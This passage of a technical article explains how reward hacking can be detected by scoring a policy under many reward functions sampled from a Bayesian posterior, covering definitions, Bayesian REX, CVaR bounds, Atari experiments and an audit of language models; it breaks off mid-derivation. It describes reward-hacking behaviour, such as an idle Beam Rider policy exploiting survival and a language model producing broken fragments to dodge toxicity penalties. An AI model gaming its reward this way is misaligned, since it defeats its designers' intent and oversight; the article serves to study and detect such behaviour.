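# Detecting reward hacking by comparing a policy's risk across a posterior over reward functions

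## Reward hacking, uncertain rewards and measures of risk

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects more reward in total. This works well as long as the reward tracks what its designer wants, but often it doesn't. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that spins in circles to pick up power-ups instead of following the course. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises while the outcome it was meant to represent gets worse.

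People usually convey what they want through data, such as demonstrations of a task or judgements that one attempt was better than another. Many different reward functions tend to fit the same data. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) proposed using that ambiguity to flag suspect policies. They scored a finished policy under a large sample of reward functions that fit the data, and looked at the low end of the scores as well as the average. If the average is high but the low end is very low, there is reason to distrust the policy. They tested this on Atari games, with mixed results.

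### Policies, returns and two kinds of reward

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a single run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Averaging over all the runs that a policy might produce gives its expected return, or value, under a reward function $R$:

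$$J(\pi, R) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

We can get the same number by counting how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state (with the same discount), multiplying each count by the reward for that action in that state, and adding up the results. The counts depend only on the policy, and the value is linear in the reward, so we can score the policy under a new reward function without running it again.

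Brown and colleagues write the reward of a state as a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w^\top \phi(s)$. The value of a policy is then $w^\top \Phi_\pi$, where $\Phi_\pi$ holds the policy's feature counts, the expected total of each feature over an episode. After estimating $\Phi_\pi$ once, they can evaluate the policy under each further reward function with a single dot product of two short vectors.

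The true reward is the function that expresses what the person wants, and nobody observes it directly. The proxy reward is the function used to train or score the agent.

### What counts as hacking

A definition of reward hacking has to specify what makes a proxy reasonable and how bad the outcome must be. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that defining it as the proxy reward rising while the true reward falls does neither. If someone trains an agent on the exact negative of the true reward, the true reward falls, but few people would call that hacking, because the function was never a reasonable proxy. If training on a sensible proxy gives mediocre results, that is disappointing but not obviously hacking either.

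Skalse and colleagues had given the first formal definition two years earlier, and it takes a different route. Two reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J(\pi, R_1) < J(\pi', R_1) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi, R_2) > J(\pi', R_2).$$

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). If the proxy rewards the attic and bedroom but omits the kitchen, the pair is not hackable, provided the robot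 either cleans a room or doesn't.

That safety disappears if the robot can randomise. Cleaning the attic on half of all days scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the kitchen every day scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stationary policies, including randomised ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy doesn't help, but finite sets of policies do allow exceptions.

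By this definition, practically every imperfect proxy is hackable, so we learn very little from finding that a particular one is. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is "arguably too strict", and they identify its symmetry as the main problem. It also counts behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward, which an optimiser is unlikely to find. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change in the process.

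Laidlaw and colleagues fill both holes with one device, a reference policy (their paper says "base policy"). Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, describes it as the behaviour that the designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behaviour that supplied the data for learning one. A function $\tilde R$ qualifies as a proxy for $R$ if the two are positively correlated over the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

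$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0.$$

Here the values $J$ are scaled to per-step averages, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the reference policy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for $\tilde R$ gets less true reward than the reference policy, that is, when $J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$.

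Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic example meets both conditions. A few self-driving cars help to regulate a stream of human drivers. The true reward is short commutes for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving. But a policy optimised for average speed learns to block the on-ramps with the self-driving cars, so that highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps stand still. Its true reward was about −57,000, against about −2,300 for a policy that imitates human driving. The researchers found the same pattern in all five environments they tried. Three of the five came from an earlier study that had already presented them as cases of reward hacking, so the agreement shows that the definition covers recognised cases, but is weaker evidence that it excludes behaviour that isn't reward hacking.

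Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a property of two reward functions, which holds if a reversal exists anywhere in the set of policies, whether or not training would ever lead there. Laidlaw's condition applies to a single trained policy and uses a threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses Laidlaw's version in its proofs, describes it as the less strict of the two. Laidlaw's definition is the natural one for a test that either flags a trained policy or doesn't. Under this definition, reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that is worse than a reference policy's under the true reward.

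The drawback is that whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the reference policy. Suppose the robot whose proxy rewards only the attic cleans only the attic. If we ignore the correlation condition, the robot is hacking when the reference policy cleans two rooms but not when it cleans one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) note in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the correlation condition places no constraint on states and actions that the reference policy never visits, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

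The term "reward hacking" is also now used more broadly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, applies it to programs that exploit a visible test suite or tamper with the environment they run in, as well as to the exploitation of a learned reward. Brown and colleagues' proposal is about the exploitation of a learned reward.

### Why the data fit many rewards

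*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives an example with four states. An expert keeps returning to one state, where chance determines whether it stays or moves to one of two others. The expert may value that state, but a high reward at either of the other two would explain the behaviour equally well, because the expert reaches them through the first. Observing the expert for longer doesn't show which explanation is correct.

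Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains even with infinite data. Some of it is harmless because it doesn't affect how policies rank. For example, adding the (discounted) change in an arbitrary "potential" of the state to each step's reward leaves the ranking unchanged, since over a whole run these additions cancel except for a term fixed by the starting state. Demonstrations by an optimal expert constrain the reward in the states the expert visits. In states the expert could reach but never enters, the reward can vary greatly, limited mainly by the requirement that going there must not earn more reward overall than what the expert did. This ambiguity matters more, because a trained agent that behaves unusually may spend its time in those states.

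Comparisons leave a different ambiguity about the reward. If people judged every possible pair of fragments of behaviour without error, the data would reveal the order of the fragments but not the distances between their values. If people instead err more often when two fragments are close in value, the frequency of errors shows how close they are. In the limit, noisy comparisons of all possible fragments then determine the reward of every transition that can occur. This result requires infinite data and an exactly correct model of the errors, whereas Brown and colleagues worked with 12 demonstrations per game, which make 66 pairs.

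### Bayes' rule for rewards

If many reward functions are plausible, some are still more plausible than others, and Bayes' rule gives the weights. Start from a prior $P(R)$, the probability of each reward function before any data. Then ask how probable the data $D$ would be if $R$ were true; this is the likelihood $P(D \mid R)$. The reward posterior is proportional to their product:

$$P(R \mid D) \propto P(D \mid R)\,P(R).$$

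Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the task, and a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably don't matter. The likelihood takes more thought because it has to describe how a person with a given reward function behaves. Most work uses one of two models of this behavior.

For demonstrations, the usual choice is a Boltzmann model, in which the demonstrator picks better actions exponentially more often:

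$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*(s,b,R)}}.$$

Here $Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The parameter $\beta$ represents confidence in the demonstrator. At $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely. At $\beta = 1$ an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and one worth two units more is about 7.4 times as likely. The likelihood of a whole demonstration is the product over its steps. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and this is its Bayesian form.

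For comparisons, the standard is the Bradley-Terry model. If $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along a trajectory $\tau$, a person ranks $\tau_j$ above $\tau_i$ with probability

$$P(\tau_j \succ \tau_i \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}.$$

Only the difference between the two totals matters. Comparisons can therefore identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A fixed bonus at every time step cancels out when the two trajectories are equally long, so comparing them gives no information about whether staying alive is valuable in itself. Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the reward, because doubling all rewards and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged.

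Researchers can't write down the posterior for a realistic task, so they draw reward samples from it. The usual algorithm, Markov chain Monte Carlo, proposes a small change to the current reward function, accepts it if the posterior probability rises, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of new to old. In the long run it visits each region of reward functions in proportion to its posterior probability. The Boltzmann likelihood makes this very slow, because computing $Q^*$ requires solving the whole task again for every proposal. Brown and colleagues put the time for one sample on an Atari game at more than ten hours on a graphics processor. With the Bradley-Terry likelihood, and with the features fixed beforehand so that only the weights vary, they drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

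*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes exact Bayesian inference over rewards as intractable in the simplest setting. When the reward model is a large neural network, people commonly use an ensemble instead. They train several reward models separately on the same data, typically from different random starting points, and treat each one as a sample from the posterior. The models should agree where the data determine the reward and can differ elsewhere, so their disagreement serves as a rough estimate of the posterior's width. However, the models aren't guaranteed to appear in proportion to their posterior probability, and an ensemble of five can give only a minimum or a spread, not a meaningful 5% quantile.

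### Ignorance about the reward and chance in the outcome

A policy's score can vary from run to run because of dice, opponents and the policy's own randomness. Separately, the score depends on the true reward function, which is unknown. Brown and colleagues' test concerns this second kind of variation.

Suppose a policy ends half its runs in a success that every reward sample scores at 10 and the other half in a failure that every sample scores at 0. Its value is 5 under every sample, so it has no risk by this test, even though its outcomes vary between runs. A second policy does the same thing on every run, but half of the reward samples score that behavior at 10 and the other half at 0. Its mean value is also 5, but the range of its values across the samples is as wide as possible.

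The measure of risk applies to the posterior over reward functions, after the expectation over chance has been taken for each one. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses the same nesting for problems with other unknowns. In practice, chance still has some effect on the measured risk, because feature counts estimated from a few runs are noisy.

### Mean, lower bound and CVaR

Suppose that a posterior consists of ten equally probable reward samples, and score two invented policies under each.

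| Policy | Values under the ten reward samples | Mean | 5% lower bound | 20% lower bound | 20% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 6.2 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Suspect | 15, 14, 15, 16, 14, 15, 15, 16, 14, −40 | 9.4 | −40 | 14 | −13 |

The suspect policy has the higher mean. A straightforward Bayesian would maximise the mean, since the policy that is optimal for the average reward function has the smallest expected loss over the posterior, as Ramachandran and Amir prove. Judging by the mean alone would therefore reveal nothing wrong with the suspect policy.

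The 5% lower bound, known in finance as value at risk (VaR), is the value that a policy exceeds under 95% of reward samples. It is computed by sorting the values from lowest to highest and taking the one 5% of the way up. With ten samples, this is the lowest value, which is 4 for the honest policy and −40 for the suspect one. This reverses the ranking, putting the honest policy first.

However, a quantile ignores how bad the values below it are. At the 20% level, the suspect policy looks safer than the honest one because its bound is its second-worst value, 14. Its worst value, −40, lies below the cut and could be −4,000 without changing the bound. The same thing can happen at 5% with a large sample, since a disaster under 4% of 100,000 reward samples would not change the 5% lower bound. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) lists this as one of the main defects of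 VaR.

Conditional value at risk, CVaR, averages over the bad tail instead of marking where it begins. At the 20% level it is the mean of the two worst values, 4.5 for the honest policy and −13 for the suspect one. When the chosen fraction doesn't fall neatly between samples, a formula that *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) takes over from earlier work on risk handles any distribution. For the worst fraction $p$ of values $X$,

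$$\text{CVaR} = \max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma - \tfrac{1}{p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, \sigma - X)\big]\Big).$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 14$, the suspect policy falls short of $\sigma$ only once, by 54, which gives $14 - 5 \times 5.4 = -13$, as before.

These risk measures are computed on values, so a lower number means higher risk. A policy with a bound of −40 is riskier than one with a bound of 4. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* uses costs instead, so the bad outcomes are in the upper tail. Papers also label VaR levels differently, so what Brown and colleagues call 0.05-VaR is VaR at level 0.95 in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*.

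All of these numbers also depend on the assumption that the reward samples share a common scale. Multiplying the tenth reward function by ten would change the −40 to −400, although the function would still rank the policies in the same order. Brown and colleagues rescale each weight vector to length 1, which makes the comparison possible, but this is a convention that isn't determined by the data.

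Under nine of the ten reward samples, the suspect policy does better than the honest policy does under any sample, and under the tenth it does far worse. With the honest policy as the reference, the posterior probability that the suspect policy is hacking is therefore one in ten. The low bound of −40 is a measure of how much would be lost if the tenth reward function were the true one.

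## The case for posterior risk as a detector

The suspect policy in the example above scores −40 under one reward function by construction. The test can catch a real hack only if the hack scores badly under a reward function that still fits the data. Brown and Niekum (2019) suggested why this might happen in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, an early version of the Atari work. Some features correlate with what the demonstrators were trying to do without producing it, and a policy can score well by overfitting to them.

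Suppose that the reward in a shooting game depends on two features, points scored and time survived. In the demonstrations, better players did more of both. Their totals were (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), in some convenient unit. A comparison depends only on the difference between two totals, and here every difference is a multiple of (1, 1). The data therefore constrain the sum of the two weights but give no information about how to divide it between them. Four of the reward functions that fit the data equally well are:

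| Weights on points and time | Ordinary policy (4 points, 4 time) | Idle policy (0 points, 50 time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 4 | 25 |
| 0, 1 | 4 | 50 |
| 2, −1 | 4 | −50 |
| Mean | 4 | 6.25 |

The ordinary policy's scores are identical because it earns points and survives in the same proportion as the demonstrators. The idle policy's scores differ by up to 100. Its mean is higher than the ordinary policy's and its minimum is much lower, which is the pattern the test is meant to detect.

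The same thing happens with more features. The Atari rewards in the study by Brown and colleagues have 64 weights, and the 66 comparisons per game can't determine them all because they involve only 12 demonstrations. Every difference in feature counts between two demonstrations is a combination of at most 11 differences, such as each demonstration minus the worst one. That leaves at least 53 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the probability of any comparison. Only the prior limits the weights in those directions. If a policy's feature counts extend far along one of them, its value will vary a lot between reward samples.

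This argument works only if the posterior includes reward functions under which the hack does badly. If the prior allowed only the second and third rows of the table, the idle policy would beat the ordinary one under every reward function, and the test would not flag it.

### Bounding the loss relative to the best policy

The test grew out of work on robots that learn from demonstrations. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed. Before using it, the hospital would want to know how much worse its policy might be than the best possible one. For a given reward function, that loss is

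$$L(\pi, R) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', R) - J(\pi, R).$$

They draw reward samples from a posterior based on the Boltzmann model, compute the policy's loss under each, and sort the losses from smallest to largest. The value 95% of the way up the list estimates the loss in a bad but plausible case. Because the sample is finite, they move a little further up the list to be 95% confident of not understating the true 95th percentile. With 1,000 independent samples, they take the 961st loss instead of the 950th.

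In tests on 200 random grid worlds with known true rewards, the bound computed from a single demonstration was as tight as an older theoretical guarantee would be with 23,146 demonstrations. The true loss stayed below this bound in about 98% of trials.

Brown and Niekum's driving experiment is closer to detecting bad behaviour. A simulated car travels faster than the surrounding traffic and has to change lanes to avoid collisions. The data consisted of one 100-step demonstration of safe driving with random lane changes. Brown and Niekum evaluated three policies. "Right-safe" avoids other cars and prefers the right lane, "on-road" changes lanes at random and ignores other cars, and "nasty" tries to hit other cars. The average numbers of collisions were 0, 13.65 and 42.75. The bounds on the loss were 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44, which rank the policies in the same order as the collisions.

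For comparison, the loss under the worst possible reward function of a fixed size, whether or not it was plausible given the demonstration, was 5.51 for right-safe, 1.93 for on-road and 4.11 for nasty, so the safest driver came last. The demonstrator had used all the lanes, and right-safe mostly used one. Collisions take up far fewer time steps than lane positions do, so this harmless difference in lane use was the largest difference in feature counts. Almost any policy has a high loss under some reward function, but that function may be very implausible. This is a good argument for taking a low quantile of a posterior instead of an absolute worst case.

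None of the three driving policies was hacking a proxy reward, so the experiment shows only that the bound can separate safe from dangerous behaviour with very little data. Brown and Niekum also used the bound to improve a policy, changing its action in one state at a time until it avoided a type of terrain. The demonstration had shown that this terrain was worse, but not how much worse. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the bound to decide what to ask the demonstrator next.

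The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The Boltzmann likelihood is slow to compute, and the loss also requires the optimal policy for every reward sample. Finding those policies is manageable on a 9-by-9 grid but not on an Atari game.

### How Bayesian REX works

Brown and colleagues removed both calculations. Their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), learns from comparisons instead of individual actions and bounds a policy's value instead of its loss.

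The 12 demonstrations of each game came from an agent at different stages of training, and the researchers ranked them by game score. They hid the score and the number of remaining lives from the images so the reward model couldn't use them. The demonstrations were not very good. In Beam Rider, a game in which the player shoots at alien ships, the best scored 1,332 and the average was 686.

The next step is to turn images into features. A neural network takes four consecutive frames and compresses them into 64 numbers. Brown and colleagues trained it on several tasks at once, so that the numbers would contain different kinds of information:

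- predicting the action taken between two frames, which depends mainly on the player's own movement;
- predicting what comes next, which requires information about short-term changes in the game;
- estimating how far apart in time two frames are, which depends on longer-term progress;
- reconstructing the image, which encourages the network to keep a bit of everything;
- predicting which of two demonstrations ranks higher.

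The ranking task was essential in Beam Rider. Without it, agents trained on the resulting rewards scored less than 200 points, against more than 5,000 with all five tasks.

They then freeze the network. Its 64 numbers are the features $\phi(s)$ in the reward, and only their weights $w$ can still change. To sample from the posterior, they add a little random noise to the current weights, rescale the result to length 1, and compute how probable the 66 rankings would be under the new weights. They accept or reject the new weights by the usual Markov chain Monte Carlo rule. The prior is uniform, except that it excludes weights that give the worst demonstration a negative return.

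In the Atari tests, they ran 200,000 of these steps, discarded the first 5,000, and kept every 20th of the rest to reduce the correlation between neighbouring samples. That left roughly 9,750 reward samples, with nearly 500 below the 5% quantile.

To test a policy, they run it 100 times, add up the 64 features over each run, and average the totals to get its feature counts $\Phi_\pi$. If each row of a matrix $W$ is one reward sample, then $W\Phi_\pi$ gives the policy's value under each sample. They sort these values and read off the 5% lower bound.

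Sampling is fast because the features are frozen. Brown and colleagues can add up the features of each demonstration once and store the totals, so evaluating a new reward function takes only 12 dot products of 64 numbers. If the whole network could change, they would have to pass every frame of every demonstration through it again for each proposal. The Bradley-Terry model also requires only the returns of the demonstrations, so they don't have to train an agent during sampling. One sample takes about 3 milliseconds, less than a ten-millionth of the time it would take with the Boltzmann likelihood.

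Bayesian REX learns less than the older method from very few demonstrations. Brown and colleagues compared the two on small grid worlds, where both are feasible. With two demonstrations, Bayesian REX had an average loss of 1.78 relative to the best policy, compared with 0.04 for the older method. This isn't surprising, because two ranked demonstrations provide only one comparison. With 20 demonstrations, the losses were 0.006 for Bayesian REX and 0.009 for the older method, even though the older method had optimal demonstrations and Bayesian REX had ranked random ones.

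The test also works on a policy from any source, and doesn't need the true reward or a description of the hack. Once the samples exist, checking another policy takes 100 runs and one multiplication.

### The bound for a Gaussian posterior

It is easier to see what produces a low bound if we assume that the weights have a Gaussian posterior with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. This is only an approximation for Bayesian REX, because its weight vectors all have length 1. A policy's value $w^\top\Phi_\pi$ is a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables, so it is Gaussian too, with mean and standard deviation

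$$m_\pi = \mu^\top \Phi_\pi, \qquad s_\pi = \sqrt{\Phi_\pi^\top \Sigma\, \Phi_\pi}.$$

A standard Gaussian variable falls below −1.645 with probability 5%. The 5% lower bound $q$ therefore satisfies $(q - m_\pi)/s_\pi = -1.645$, which gives

$$q_\pi = m_\pi - 1.645\, s_\pi.$$

The standard deviation is large when the feature counts are large in directions where the data leave the weights uncertain. A policy can have a high mean and a very low bound if its standard deviation is much larger than its mean.

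If a policy repeated exactly the same mixture of features for ten times as long, its mean, standard deviation and bound would all be multiplied by ten. Length can therefore make a negative bound much more negative, but it can't turn a positive bound negative. The bound is negative only if the standard deviation exceeds about 61% of the mean, and running for longer doesn't change that ratio.

### A rule for flagging policies

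Brown and colleagues compare means and bounds in tables and discuss what they find. They give no threshold at which a policy becomes suspect. One rule that fits their reasoning needs a set $T$ of trusted policies, whose behaviour somebody has already checked. It flags a policy $\pi$ if

$$m_\pi > \max_{t \in T} m_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad q_\pi < \min_{t \in T} q_t.$$

In other words, the policy has a higher mean than every trusted policy and a lower bound than any of them.

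Both conditions are necessary. A policy with a low bound may only be bad at the task, and one with a high mean may be good at it. Reward hacking requires a gain in proxy reward, and here the mean serves as the proxy. Because value is linear in the reward, a policy's mean value over the posterior equals its value under the average reward function, which is an obvious one to train an agent on. A bound below those of the trusted policies is then a warning that the policy's true value could be much lower than its proxy value.

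The comparison with trusted policies also restores a reference point that Brown and colleagues gave up when they switched from measuring losses, which are zero for the best policy, to measuring values. Without a reference point, a bound of −100 could be alarming in one game and normal in another.

The result depends on which policies are in the trusted set. Adding a very poor one lowers the smallest trusted bound, so a suspect policy has to look worse before the rule flags it. A test closer to the definition of hacking would count the reward samples under which the suspect policy does worse than a single reference policy, as in the example with ten reward samples. The published means and bounds aren't enough for this count, because they don't show which reward samples produced which values.

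### The idle policy in Beam Rider

The clearest detection comes from Beam Rider. Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true game score and saved four versions of it, policies A to D, after 25, 325, 800 and 1,450 updates. Their values under the posterior rose with their true scores, but so did the lengths of their games, so the reward functions may have been partly rewarding survival. To check, the researchers tried a No-Op policy, which never acts. In Beam Rider it survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps.

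| Policy | Mean | 5% lower bound | Implied standard deviation | True score | Length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 480.6 | 1,372.6 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 6.6 | 703.4 | 1,412.8 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 12.5 | 1,828.5 | 2,389.9 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 15.9 | 2,586.7 | 2,965.0 |
| No-Op | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 1,009 | 0.0 | 99,994.0 |

The standard deviations come from the Gaussian formula, not from the paper. Each one is the gap between the mean and the bound, divided by 1.645.

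No-Op has by far the highest mean of the five policies, although it never scores a point, and its bound is far below the others. If A to D are the trusted policies, the rule flags any policy with a mean above 57.6 and a bound below 7.9, so it flags No-Op. It would not flag any of A to D by comparison with the others, because among those four a higher mean always comes with a higher bound.

The standard deviations of A to D are about 30% of their means, while No-Op's is about ten times its mean. If No-Op's values were roughly Gaussian, about 46% of the reward samples would give it a negative value. Its mean of 102.5 is a small remainder after large positive and negative values mostly cancel, much as in the two-feature example, so it doesn't show that idling is consistently fairly good across the reward samples.

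Most of the effect comes from the length of the game. Per step, No-Op's mean reward is about a nineteenth of D's, and its standard deviation is about twice D's. Its game lasts 34 times as long as D's. This supports the researchers' explanation that No-Op exploits survival, but it also means a simple limit on episode length would have caught the same policy.

The researchers also chose No-Op by hand because they expected it to exploit the reward. Agents trained on the posterior's mean reward and on its single most probable reward function did not learn this policy, and averaged more than 5,500 points in Beam Rider, over four times the score of the best demonstration. The experiment shows that the test can detect one exploit that the mean reward misses, but not whether it would detect an exploit found by an optimiser. Brown and colleagues cautiously call worst-case reasoning "one potential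 way" to detect such policies.

The Bayesian REX experiments included one exploit that came from training. An earlier version of the method, which used fewer tasks to train its features, had produced a policy that moves quickly left and right to stay between the enemies' lines of fire. The experiments compared the first 2,000 steps of this policy with a policy trained on the true score and one trained on the Bayesian REX reward. The evasive policy scored 2.2 points. Under the posterior, it had a mean of 28.8 and a bound of 10.2, both the lowest of the three. The posterior therefore correctly ranked the evasive policy last, but the mean alone would have done so without the spread. The policy had also been trained on an earlier reward, not the one used to evaluate it.

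In the same comparison, however, the bound failed to warn of a low-scoring policy. The policy trained on the true score made 2,135.2 points, with a mean of 36.7 and a bound of 19.5. The policy trained on the Bayesian REX reward made only 649.4 points but had a mean of 68.1 and a bound of 38.1. Both the mean and the bound ranked the second policy higher, although it scored less than a third as much.

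The No-Op result doesn't depend entirely on this way of sampling rewards. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with dropout, an approximation that takes less compute and switches off random parts of the reward network to get 50 versions of it. No-Op again had the highest mean of the hand-picked policies, 171.2 against 63.5 for D, and a bound of −3,385.7. With an ensemble of five reward models, No-Op's mean was already far below the others, so the mean wasn't misleading. Brown and Niekum had seen the high mean and low bound in Breakout in 2019, with slightly different features and a different rule for scaling the weights. Results in the other games of the 2020 study were mixed.

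### Deceptive human play

No-Op does nothing, which makes it an easy case in some respects. An exploit that looked like real play would be a harder test, so one of the researchers played Beam Rider and Enduro, a car-racing game, in several different ways.

In Beam Rider, the "adversarial" player moves and shoots as if playing normally but tries not to hit anything. The "pessimal" player steers towards enemy bullets and doesn't shoot. In Enduro, the aim is to pass other cars. The "periodic" player alternates between passing cars and falling behind. The "neutral" player stays beside the last car, and the "ram" player drives fast and tries to crash into as many cars as possible. All runs within each game have the same length.

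| Game and style of play | Mean | 5% lower bound | Gap | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, good | 12.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 1,092 |
| Beam Rider, bad | 10.7 | 4.5 | 6.2 | 396 |
| Beam Rider, adversarial | 8.4 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 176 |
| Beam Rider, pessimal | 6.6 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Enduro, good | 246.7 | −113.2 | 359.9 | 177 |
| Enduro, periodic | 230.0 | −130.4 | 360.4 | 44 |
| Enduro, neutral | 190.8 | −160.6 | 351.4 | 0 |
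| Enduro, ram | 148.4 | −214.3 | 362.7 | 0 |

The bound ranks the styles correctly in both games. Brown and colleagues take the Beam Rider result as evidence that the learned reward responds to destroying enemies and avoiding bullets, not just to flying around and shooting. That seems fair, especially since equal episode lengths rule out survival time as an explanation.

But the mean ranks the policies in the same order as the bound. The gap between the two hardly varies within a game, at about 6 in Beam Rider and about 360 in Enduro, and in Beam Rider it is widest for the good player. Subtracting a nearly constant number from every mean can't reveal anything new, so these results are evidence that the reward features are good, not that disagreement exposes deception. If the good run were the trusted one, the flagging rule wouldn't flag any of the deceptive runs, because none has a higher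 mean than the good run.

The Enduro numbers also show why a negative bound isn't enough to condemn a policy. Even the good player has one.

### Bayesian audits of language models

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, applied similar ideas to language models, with the aim of working out what objective a model's training had instilled. In their main experiment they started with a model and a version of it that they had trained to write less toxic text. They gave both models the same prompts and treated each answer from the trained model as preferred to the corresponding answer from the original. The reward is again a weighted sum of frozen features, which come from the language model's own internal representation of the text, and the likelihood is again Bradley-Terry. They approximate the posterior with a Gaussian in which the weights are independent of each other.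 Under that approximation, the variance of an answer's reward is

$$\operatorname{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, \phi_i(o)^2,$$

where $\phi_i(o)$ is the $i$-th feature of answer $o$ and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its weight.

One of their experiments compares the variance with the mean. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to identify the affected answers from a single score per answer. They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen affected answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. A toxicity classifier reached 0.55 to 0.58, the mean reward 0.63 to 0.71, and the variance of the reward 0.86 to 0.88. Unlike with the human demonstrations in Atari, the variance here contains a lot of information that the mean doesn't.

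It is less clear that the information concerns exploitation. Bou and colleagues describe the keywords as irrelevant, not as correlated with low toxicity in the training data, so they are a different kind of feature from survival time in Beam Rider. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with an answer's distance from the training data. Some such correlation is likely given the formula, in which the variance grows with the squared size of the features. The researchers present the correlation as a strength because it shows the method can flag unfamiliar inputs.

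Treating the weights as independent also makes hacks harder to detect. In the example with points and time, the data determined the sum of the two weights but not how it was split between them. An approximation with independent weights can't represent a precise sum together with an uncertain split. The standard way of fitting it, which Bou and colleagues use, tends to understate the uncertainty in both weights in such cases. That would hide the disagreement about the idle policy that the test relies on.

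They also produced a case of reward hacking in a language model. They divided their data into five batches and updated the posterior after each one. When they trained the original model on the average reward from the first batch, it learned to avoid toxic words by breaking off or producing fragments such as "Edit. And". After the second batch, training on the updated reward gave fluent and relevant answers. This fits the idea that agents exploit weights that the data leave uncertain, although the first reward function also came from less data and may have been less accurate.

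These broken-off answers would be a natural test for the method of Brown and colleagues, because they came from real optimisation against an uncertain reward. One could average the features of the model's answers over many prompts, calculate the mean and the 5% lower bound under the first posterior, and compare both with the original model's. Bou and colleagues measure the uncertainty of individual answers and don't report a bound for the policy. Their models were also fairly small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and a toxicity classifier replaced human judgement.

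## The case that disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

The flagging rule caught the idle No-Op policy in Beam Rider because the reward samples disagreed about it. If all of them had overvalued survival, No-Op would have had a high mean and a high lower bound, and the rule would not have flagged it. The main objection to the test is that reward functions inferred from the same data by similar methods tend to share errors, and a shared error produces no disagreement.

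In the August 2026 preprint *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab state the objection mathematically. They use "judge" to mean a language model or reward model that scores answers to a prompt. The algebra applies to anything that produces scores, so we can replace "judge" with "reward sample" and "answer" with "policy".

### What averaging cancels and what disagreement measures

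Suppose $J$ judges score an answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ on a common scale. The score from judge $j$ is

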